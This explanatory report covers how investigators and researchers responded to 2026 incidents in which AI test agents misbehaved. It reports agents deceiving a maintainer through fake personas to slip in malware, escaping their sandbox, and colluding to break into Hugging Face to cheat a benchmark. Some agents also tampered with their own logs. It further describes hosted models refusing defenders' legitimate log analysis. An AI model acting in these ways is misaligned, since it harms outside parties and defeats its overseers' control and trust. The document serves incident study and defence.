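# Rapid research collaborations after AI incidents: how open-source developers and alignment researchers coordinate urgent safety work

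## What is a rapid collaboration after an AI incident, and who takes part?

A rapid collaboration after an AI incident is joint work that people from several organisations begin in response to the incident, within days or weeks of it. They may be security staff, unpaid programmers, academics, officials or employees of the companies that build AI models. Some groups work under contract in an office, while others are strangers on a message board. In the last week of July 2026, for instance, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, posted a warning to the creator of a network-scanning program called myNetwork that a code change proposed by another user contained hidden malware. Two accounts replied that the change was harmless, but the creator eventually sided with Demir and rejected it. Reuters (2026) later reported that Demir, who thought he was arguing with a human, had been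 dealing with a single AI agent (an AI model that works through a task by itself, over many steps) that ran both accounts. The agent was part of a safety test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body.

myNetwork is open-source software, which means that anyone may download and inspect its code. Such a project has a maintainer, a person, often unpaid, who decides which changes enter it. Other people propose changes by pull request, and the maintainer accepts or rejects each one. Malware that gets through can reach everybody who installs the program; security specialists call this a supply-chain attack. For ordinary flaws there is a settled custom, coordinated vulnerability disclosure: whoever finds the flaw tells the project privately and publishes after a fix is ready. The agreed period of secrecy is an embargo. AISI kept to a similar order that summer. It told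 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts myNetwork's code, about the agent's activity before it published its own account, *Incident Report* (2026).

Whether the myNetwork affair was an AI incident depends on the definition. In the narrow sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Rapid collaborations form after both. The myNetwork affair was a near miss in this sense, because AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some of the agents' actions had limited effects outside the test. The partly AI-written entry on the case in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's public monitor of AI incidents, *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), counts the attempted sabotage and the fake personas as harm in themselves. Brennen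 (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a set of recommendations from the investment firm In-Q-Tel, includes potential harm in the definition. The wider definition suits people who have to decide whether to mobilise, since they rarely know yet how much damage there is. The narrow one is better for learning from the events afterwards, because it separates attempts from damage.

### Who takes part, and what each can supply

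The evidence after an incident is usually held in several places. The affected organisation has logs, which record connections, logins and commands on its machines. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could see what had happened on its machines but not the agents' reasoning. Whoever ran an agent has the transcript, which records the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results during a task. The model's developer has the model itself and its training history, which investigators need to check whether some stage of training rewarded the bad behaviour.

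In AISI's case, these things were split between the institute, which had run the agents and had the transcripts; GitHub, which controlled the accounts the agents had opened; and Anthropic and OpenAI, which had built the models. AISI could establish from the transcripts that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI is still working with both companies on the rest of the inquiry.

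Maintainers know the code, including parts that no outsider has read, and only they can merge or reject a change. A security team from a large company may write a flawless fix and still have to wait for a single maintainer to review it.

Alignment researchers study whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and how to make them do so. They take part because AI incidents often have no human attacker. In-Q-Tel analysed 169 publicly reported incidents between 1988 and 2021, and Brennen classes 95 per cent of them as unintentional. The sample predates today's agents, but the operators of the 2026 tests also had not asked for the attacks. In such cases, investigators need to know why a system acted as it did, and whether it treated its target as real or as part of an exercise. This work is closer to alignment research than to tracing intruders. After the Hugging Face intrusion,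 two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating these questions. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Volunteers such as Demir contribute their attention and spare time. They usually have access only to what is public, and nobody can make them stay. Still, AISI says the damage was limited partly because a member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment.

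Governments mostly warn and advise, and they can also receive formal reports. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, runs a free early-warning service. AISI's role in July was more unusual because it had set up the test that went wrong, had the technical staff to investigate, and published the findings.

AISI combined automated scanning of transcripts with manual analysis by experts. An investigator who uses a hosted AI model to scan transcripts must send the evidence to the company that runs the model and accept its rules on what the model will answer. Investigators can avoid both constraints by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines.

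### Who wrote the evidence

Most of the evidence on these collaborations comes from case reports, many of them written by participants. AISI acknowledges that its own test design contributed to the event it investigated. Wijk and colleagues worked inside the company whose agents they were studying, and OpenAI could redact their text; they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. One of the three investigators also published a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Journalists provide some outside checking. Reuters compared Demir's story with archived messages and emails from the time, but could not reach the creator of myNetwork. Even candid reports leave the evidence biased towards groups that managed to form, because those that tried and failed seldom write one.

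Disaster sociology has studied improvised cooperation since the 1950s and has much more research to draw on. *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1993) cites over 535 field studies by a single American institute, the Disaster Research Center. Yet *Emergent groups and spontaneous volunteers in urban disaster response* (Twigg and Mosel, 2017), a review of 120 documents on volunteers, found that individual case studies predominate there too. The field also has a reason to value early accounts, even from people with a stake in the events. *Facing Hazards and Disasters* (US National Research Council, 2006) describes data on disaster response as perishable, because what researchers collect from organisations later is likely to be distorted and incomplete.

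### Four types of group

Quarantelli and his colleague Russell Dynes published a classification of groups in disasters in 1968 which is useful here. Dynes and Quarantelli (1976), in *Organizational Communications and Decision Making in Crises*, derive it from two variables. A group's tasks during the emergency may be its regular ones or new ones, and it may work in the structure it had before or in a new one. Crossing the two gives four types, to which they attach these examples:

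| | Regular tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Old structure** | Established: city police direct traffic around an area that a tornado has struck | Extending: a construction company uses its men and equipment to dig through debris |
| **New structure** | Expanding: Red Cross volunteers run a shelter after a hurricane | Emergent: a city engineer, a county civil defence director, a state highway official and an army engineer coordinate the response to a flood |

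In *Disaster Research Center Typology Update*, a review of recent work on disaster volunteers, Atsumi (2025) confirms the scheme and finds that it is still widely used. The participants of 2026 can be sorted the same way, though none fits perfectly.

GitHub was an established group. It suspended the agent's fake personas under its existing policies on deception and hacking, which is routine work for such a site. It also worked with AISI on a less routine job, notifying the users the model had interacted with. Telling a volunteer programmer that he has been arguing with a model in a government test fits Quarantelli's observation that disasters create tasks no agency is normally responsible for, such as compiling lists of missing persons, and that someone eventually has to take them on.

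AISI's inquiry resembles an expanding group. The institute regularly investigates what AI models do, and for this inquiry it sought to bring in staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, with METR as independent reviewer. But expanding groups often exist on paper before a disaster, as the Red Cross shelter does, whereas AISI was still discussing the scope of METR's review when it published.

OpenAI comes closest to the extending type, as an existing company that took on the unfamiliar task of hosting outsiders while they examined its agents' misconduct. How unfamiliar the task was is debatable, because developers already let selected outsiders study their models, and AISI tests some of those models with the safety filters switched off.

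The three researchers who worked at OpenAI are the best candidate for an emergent group, one with a new structure and tasks new to its members, but they fit loosely on both counts. Two of them were already colleagues, the third had a contract with METR, and analysing model behaviour was hardly new to any of them. They also do not match Twigg and Mosel's description of groups that form unplanned, with a shifting membership and little or no leadership. The engineers and officials in the flood example are a closer parallel, since they too were professionals who used their ordinary expertise in an arrangement that had not existed the week before.

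Demir has no place in the table. It sorts groups, and he acted alone; disaster researchers would call him a spontaneous volunteer.

A large response contains several types of organisation at once, and the type depends on the level one looks at. Frykmer, Uhr and Bergström (2015), in *Organised behaviour in the Swedish fire and rescue service*, interviewed 24 officers who had fought a huge wildfire in 2014. The single fire crew was established, its sector was expanding because soldiers and forest owners had joined it, and the group that coordinated the fire service with everybody else was emergent. The officers complained of an unclear chain of command, and one recalled that decisions from meetings held every five or six hours never reached the field. The researchers suspect that the mixture of types contributed to these problems. They also found it hard to justify their choice of units to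 classify, and they found that four categories were too few.

Dynes and Quarantelli give a reason to expect such friction. An organisation can coordinate by plan, using schedules and rules fixed beforehand, or by feedback, through a constant exchange of new information between people at the same level. New tasks and new members make a group more varied and less formal, which pushes it towards feedback. Police and fire departments traditionally work by plan, often refuse unfamiliar tasks, and have great difficulty using volunteers. Company security teams that follow a written response plan may plausibly have the same trouble with outside researchers who arrive during an incident, though this is conjecture.

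Atsumi objects instead that the scheme is static, while groups move between its categories. He cites a volunteer network from the 1995 Kobe earthquake that kept its improvised character for fifteen years while taking on some features of an established body, and a New Zealand student volunteer organisation that lies dormant between disasters and takes a different form when needed again. A classification made in the week of an incident is therefore a poor guide to whether the group will last.

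### Three jobs

A rapid collaboration may aim to stop the harm, find out what happened, or prevent a repeat. These goals have different deadlines and often involve different people, though all three are often called "the response". AISI received its first alert on the morning of 28 July, when its monitoring showed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the machines. The review of the 122 runs took hours and days more, and its conclusions about what the agent understood remain mixed. Prevention is slower still. AISI is building real-time test monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, and is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

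Containing an AI incident cannot wait until its cause is understood. Brennen notes that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, and recommends that every system have a plan, written before deployment, for what to do with it in the meantime. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, defines reporting as a formal notice to an authority, and response as the work of containing an incident and recovering from it. It lists as a common pitfall the assumption that a reporting mandate can substitute for the capacity to respond.

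METR has called for more third-party investigations, run by people outside the company whose system was involved. According to The Decoder's article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they colluded. Investigators would then look for the root cause of the misbehaviour, including whether particular training runs reinforced it, and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would address that cause. METR accepts that the full process could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower inquiries to get basic facts out sooner.

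AISI's findings show that correcting a prompt can leave the cause of a violation in place. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat the task as impossible by permitted means, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. Staff can correct a prompt in minutes. But in some runs, the agent had all the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended and still went out of bounds.

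## How did Hugging Face and others reconstruct the July 2026 intrusion?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, using a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) called ExploitGym. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and ran them in an environment without direct internet access. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the tasks, and broke into its systems to take them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model. Hugging Face had to stop the attack and reconstruct it without knowing any of this, and OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

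### From detection to the public timeline

The intrusion lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, for which Satter, Seetharaman and Cai of Reuters spoke to Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real security warnings from daily noise. A combination of such warnings revealed the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face could have noticed it sooner, because several security tools had detected parts of the attack, but the alerts had too low a priority and nobody connected them while it was under way, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT firm noze's summary of the company's later report. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on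 any day of the week.

The security team cut off the intruder's network access, closed the flaws it had used and rebuilt the affected machines. The team also replaced the stolen passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems. The company brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

On Thursday 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole attack. It said it did not know which model the agent ran on and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, considers this the right level of certainty for a first notice.

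OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the intrusion began. Its August technical report describes an alert on 27 June that staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages to the test machines. Staff took the service offline, fixed the flaw, told Artifactory's maker, and let cyber testing resume on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

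According to its own report, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as an ordinary customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the enquiry to 16 July. Wolf and others told Reuters that the two companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. That date is compatible with the earlier enquiry if Wolf did not count a customer's question as communication about the hack. However, an OpenAI spokeswoman said that the Reuters article contained several inaccuracies, without specifying them.

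On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised a new alert about Artifactory, and about five and a half hours later staff began to shut down the ExploitGym runs. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. It also said its investigation had turned up the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which meant that the two teams had been working on the same incident.

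OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July, crediting Hugging Face with stopping the activity and starting the forensic work before the two teams were in contact. OpenAI also said that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That fits the alert of 19 July, but by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for almost six days, and OpenAI linked the activity to the attack only with Hugging Face's help.

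By 24 July, AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details (Fortune, 2026), and the company promised a technical report once it had finished its review. Hugging Face published its reconstruction first, on 27 July, as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), to which OpenAI contributed. OpenAI added a few details the next day, and on 29 July it announced that the security company CrowdStrike was checking its understanding of events and that METR and Redwood Research were assessing the models' behaviour.

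The authorities' role is harder to trace. People familiar with the investigation told Satter and colleagues that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed the hack. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still listed the date of that alert as an open question, and the FBI declined to comment. OpenAI also communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, a spokesperson confirmed in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. What officials did with the information is not public.

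### How the investigators read the logs

Hugging Face first had to find out what the intruder had touched. The team used its own AI agents to read the full log of the intruder's actions, which contained more than 17,000 events. These agents put the events in order, identified traces that defenders can use to recognise the same intruder, listed the credentials it had handled, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Nobody did the same job by hand for comparison, but the estimate is plausible because most of the intruding agent's actions failed, and a person would have had to read through thousands of failed attempts.

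The most urgent task was to list the stolen credentials, because a stolen key works until somebody replaces it. The intruder had encrypted much of its traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets in it, according to noze. The team found the rest after working out the encryption key with the help of its AI model. Hugging Face had also begun replacing other credentials as a precaution, which gave it some protection if the team missed any.

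Hugging Face also needed the agents' own logs to reconstruct the full timeline. While fighting off the intrusion, it managed to retrieve some of them from the machine the agents had attacked from, which belonged to neither company. It translated these logs into individual commands and matched them with its own platform's records. According to the summary reproduced in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the resulting timeline covers about 17,600 actions, which the team grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July, two days before the break-in itself, to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Activity peaked on 11 July, with 7,677 actions.

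The timeline had four lead authors and more than 130 other signatories. It was published eleven days after the first disclosure, so the time saved was mostly in forming an initial picture of the intrusion. Decoding the remaining traffic, checking it against other records and agreeing on a text still took most of two weeks.

Hugging Face could not determine from this analysis who was responsible. The team could see from the logs that the intruder was an automated agent, but the same agent software can run on many models and for many owners. In its disclosure, the company considered a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed and an open-weight model without restrictions, but not a developer's internal test. It learned the answer on 20 July, when people at Hugging Face and OpenAI compared lists of credentials and accounts. They might have found it sooner if someone had shown OpenAI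 the name of its server on 17 July, since OpenAI would presumably have recognised it. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had noticed the name by then.

Hugging Face also had to infer the agent's motive. It concluded that, "as far as we were able to infer", the agent wanted to cheat on its test. OpenAI, which had the transcripts, reached the same conclusion.

The findings about damage have limits too. Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test and a related benchmark. OpenAI's August report also records the download of four private code repositories, which don't count as customer content because they belonged to Hugging Face. Dubach notes more generally that finding no bulk copying in the logs searched cannot establish that no data left the company.

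The July reconstruction also did not go back far enough to catch the first probing. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts on or before 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that two outside experts found this consistent with the agents' known behaviour, and that there was no sign of a breach in May. OpenAI had disclosed one part of the episode in August. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks the July attack might not have happened if OpenAI had caught the probing at the time.

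Outsiders have checked only fragments of the July timeline. In *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, the security firm HiddenLayer describes 510 files it recovered from public repositories that the agent had used for storage. The files cover less than nine hours of the campaign.

### Guardrail lockout

Hugging Face first tried to analyze its logs with leading models, using their developers' commercial interfaces, before switching to a different model. To reconstruct the intrusion, the team submitted large amounts of raw evidence: the commands the intruder had run, the malicious code it had planted, and the messages it had used to control the machines. The services' safety filters blocked these requests. This was a case of guardrail lockout, a hosted model's refusal to help a defender because the request looks like an attack. Such filters classify a request largely by its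 content, and a request to explain malicious code can look much the same whether it comes from an investigator or a criminal.

Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but in the July timeline it identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which had refused "a large part of that work", as quoted by Forlini. The models evidently fulfilled some requests, but an investigator cannot rely on a tool that may refuse to analyze the next log file.

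The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. According to noze, the team used a compressed version published by Nvidia. This meant that no provider could block the requests, and the stolen credentials in the evidence stayed on the team's machines. Keeping them there would have mattered even if providers had allowed the requests, because a company has good reason not to share its credentials with anyone else during a break-in.

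Hugging Face complained that the filters had held up the defenders while no usage policy restrained the attacker. It wrote this before anyone knew who the attacker was, and it turned out to be right, because OpenAI had switched off the filters it applies to its public models. Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its feedback on to the providers. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to vet it before an incident.

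Smaller organisations may struggle to do the same. In the comments on the disclosure, one reader asked whether a company without expensive hardware could analyse such an attack. Another replied that four small AI computers would be enough to run GLM-5.2, but gave no test results.

Another possible remedy is for providers of hosted models to approve legitimate defenders. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, through which security teams can apply to use its models for defensive work. Such a scheme could prevent many refusals if a team joins before it needs help. The team would still have to send its evidence to the provider, and in July the provider would have been the company whose agents had caused the breach.

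### Do defenders need open models?

The lockout soon became part of a policy debate. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, cited it when launching the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that promotes open tools for defenders. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* quotes its argument that defenders who cannot inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own infrastructure are at a disadvantage just when speed matters most. Nvidia also argued that open models would let more organisations defend themselves and keep their data private. Alliance members and other companies, including OpenAI, signed an open letter asking American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models.

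Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied the same day. He agreed that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and said that Anthropic had never advocated banning them. He rejected the letter's claim that open access necessarily makes safeguards easier or helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks open access is at least as likely to do the opposite in fields where attackers have a strong built-in advantage. Developers also cannot recall an open model after releasing it. Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to determine whether a particular model raises the risk.

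The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nvidia is asking what a defender needs during an attack. Hugging Face's experience is good evidence on that, since it shows that a skilled team can lose access to the leading hosted models in the middle of an investigation and that an open model can replace them. Amodei is asking about the total effect of releasing a model to everybody, which depends on how many attacks it makes possible as well as how many it helps to stop. The July incident offers little evidence on that, because the attacking models were closed ones that their own developer was testing. It does show that keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee that it won't harm outsiders.

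Hugging Face estimated that the AI analysis saved days, which is a large advantage while an intruder may still hold working credentials. But this gain in speed does not establish Help Net Security's claim that an effective defence would have been impossible without the switch.

All the main parties also had a commercial interest. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, Nvidia sells the hardware that people run them on, and Anthropic sells access to the models that refused. By September, Nvidia had bought Hugging Face.

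### The other companies involved

The attack passed through several companies besides OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agents launched it from a machine on Modal, a cloud computing platform, where a customer had left an application open to the internet. Modal's main role in the response was to establish how far the damage went, and it confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". Hugging Face published its timeline on 27 July, and Reuters reported the next day that the agent had accessed Modal's systems. On 29 July Hugging Face amended the timeline to make clear that the weak point had been the customer's application. If the platform itself had failed, Modal's other customers would have had to check their own systems.

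JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, took part in what was largely a standard coordinated vulnerability disclosure. OpenAI privately told it about the flaws the agents had exploited and others found in the review, and the two companies reproduced the problems and tested the fixes together. Willison (2026) points out in the blog note *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes list eight separate flaws.

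OpenAI also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the incident. It did not name the services and said it would notify their owners directly. Those owners depended on OpenAI's review to learn what had happened. Hugging Face stated that the maintainers of ExploitGym were not involved in running the test.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem

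The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on computer security, produced its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) through a different sort of collaboration. Several hundred chief information security officers from the alliance's community, who are in charge of security at their companies, contributed to the post-mortem or reviewed it, and Hugging Face supplied information. It came out on 27 July, the same day as the technical timeline and six days after OpenAI admitted its part.

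The security officers could work this quickly because they had a narrower job than Hugging Face's engineers, who had to decode the evidence. The officers mostly had to decide what other companies should learn from it. They listed signs that an intruder is an AI agent, such as repeating actions that have already succeeded, following a brilliant move with a pointless one, working on many things in parallel, or producing thousands of lines of invented log text. They expect these signs to change as models improve. The group also recorded which measures had worked for Hugging Face, above all replacing credentials on a large scale and using AI to reconstruct the timeline, and drew up a checklist with deadlines of a week, a month and a quarter.

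The post-mortem may be less accurate because it was written quickly. It describes two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and a final day of intense activity. In Hugging Face's figures, the busiest day was in the middle, followed by 3,892 actions the next day and 1,130 on the last. The post-mortem also mentions three partial datasets of test solutions, while the timeline lists five datasets, although the two counts may differ because one covers what the agent copied and the other what it opened.

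The alliance and noze also disagree somewhat about the main lesson. The alliance warns that basic security hygiene alone cannot stop autonomous agents, and recommends that companies treat every agent they run as an insider with special privileges and firm limits. In noze's view, the most solid lesson has little to do with AI, because ordinary configuration mistakes, such as an account with far more rights than it needed, made the intrusion serious. Both can be right, because an agent that tries thousands of routes in a weekend will find mistakes that a human intruder might have missed, which makes correcting them more urgent even if some will always remain.

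The security officers also asked who pays when a company's agent harms somebody by accident. Help Net Security describes Hugging Face's admission to the trusted access programme as the settlement between the two companies, but it left that question unanswered. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped its author's control. Prosecutors in that case could prove that the worm's author meant to access other people's computers, but OpenAI's staff had not asked for the attack and did not know about it until it was over.

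## What could outside alignment researchers learn in six days at OpenAI?

By late July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI had worked out most of what the agents did on Hugging Face's servers, but knew much less about why. On 28 July, METR published a proposal for answering such questions, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A model's propensities are what it tends to do, rather than what it can do. METR asked AI companies to log cases in which agents act against people's intentions and to investigate the worst of them in depth. It wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. The Decoder reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report, published two months earlier, documented 44 such cases at major developers, including escapes from test environments and invented results.

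To choose a remedy, developers need to know why a model took a harmful action. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that such an action does not prove the model is misaligned, because the model may have had benign reasons for it. If a model used a forbidden command by mistake, a simple filter that blocks the command may be enough. A model that is deliberately subverting its restrictions will get around the filter, and its developer will need sturdier and more expensive measures.

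### What METR proposed and what OpenAI agreed to

METR wants investigators to establish the basic facts about models, safeguards and collusion. It also wants them to ask whether an agent took active steps to deceive people, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. When looking into the root cause, they would also ask whether the behaviour appeared suddenly.

Answering these questions requires a lot of access. According to METR, investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They also need complete transcripts or the original test environments, and interviews with staff. To look for causes, they would run classifiers (models instructed to spot a given behaviour) over the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents happened during training. The most thorough investigations would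 include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model's behaviour changes.

On 29 July, the day after the proposal appeared, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It would answer seven questions, which Wijk and colleagues list in their report. In shortened form, they are:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
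2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did separate agents collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It was a reasonable question and its answer explained a good deal, though the request could be read as an invitation to blame the test instead of the model.

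The agreement left out three of METR's topics: how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done more serious harm under other conditions. The third-party investigation was therefore not a root-cause investigation. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and planned remedies. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data the investigators saw came from the last week of that period.

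One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many of them accepted assignments from agents they had just encountered. The investigators could not follow this up because of the limits on their investigation.

The access they received was also narrower than METR's list:

| What METR says investigators need | What the three investigators had |
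|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind most of the activity |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments | About 1,300 transcripts, after two requests for more data |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Classifiers run over training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ablation tests, for the most thorough work | Outside the agreed scope |

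OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it limited the investigators to studying the model's past behaviour. They couldn't, for instance, give it a solvable version of the same task to see if it still cheated.

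### Three visits

OpenAI had planned for the investigation to last two days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood started on the evening of 29 July and finished at 10 p.m. on 31 July. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the "message board", a part of the Artifactory package service where the agents had left each other messages. The investigators asked for broader data and received about 200 more transcripts and then, late on the last day, the full board of about 1.2 million entries. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they had little idea how complete the data were and had barely had time to look at the board.

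OpenAI invited the investigators back. On 3 August, they sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to check for gaps, and offered to go ahead without those data if the report could state the limitation clearly. OpenAI chose to go ahead without them because collecting everything would have taken much longer. During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators began tracing messages to the agents that had written them, and found that the transcripts they had covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and put the share at roughly 30 per cent.

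OpenAI then assembled a fuller set of transcripts for a third visit, on 15 and 16 August. It had picked many of the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the new set, it used a simple search for any agent that had used the main board, which found 1,196 transcripts. This brought the total to about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long.

The extra visits substantially changed the findings. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They also thought that PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the messages, meant a stage in a joint project, when it was part of the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. All the report's graphs and most of its analysis are based on data supplied for the third visit. If the investigation had ended after the planned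 two days, the public would have received a provisional account based on less than a third of the activity.

The work was expensive, though OpenAI paid the investigators nothing. Wijk and colleagues say METR's policy rules out payment for such assessments but allows free credits for using a company's models. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in credits, or nearly $70,000 a day. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast they could use its models tenfold between the first visit and the third. According to its list of updates, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August, partly for investigating incidents, so it could afford to donate its staff's time. A university group would struggle to do this work without similar funding and credits.

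OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks interfered with the investigators' analysis at first, until the company let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters. Hugging Face had to switch to another model when it had the same problem, but the investigators could ask OpenAI's staff for help.

### Checking for missing transcripts

Since OpenAI had selected the transcripts, the investigators compared them with the board, a second record of the same events, to check whether any important ones were missing. They drew 100 random messages posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding fragments of files. An AI agent then searched the transcripts for the point at which each message was written. If transcripts from many active agents were missing, many of the messages would not appear in the search.

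The search traced 93 of the messages to the exact actions that produced them. For six others, it identified an agent that had probably written the message, or a script that had sent it, but not the action itself. In most of these cases, the transcript ended too early or lost a stretch of activity when the agent's machine reset. One message had no identifiable author.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90 per cent of it. The sample only narrowly supports the first figure, because one miss in 100 messages is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 5 per cent. The second figure is consistent with an independent estimate that 3 to 4 per cent of the activity was lost to resets.

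Both records came from OpenAI, so the check would miss any agent absent from both. The agents also communicated in other places, including an earlier board and outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of their unsanctioned communication on Artifactory. The investigators found this consistent with what they saw but did not examine it carefully. Some agents also tampered with their own records, which the investigators detected in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Every successful case they found was a small test, but they cannot rule out having missed others.

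The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to order the main events, but not always to order two actions where the record is sparse.

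### What the agents were doing

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks from 7 July and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Roughly 1,200 of them found and used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The count of 1.2 million entries is much higher because the agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The internal model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

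Three hours after the first message on the board, a request for help with an impossible task, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and hundreds abandoned other projects to join in. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part, some perhaps only briefly.

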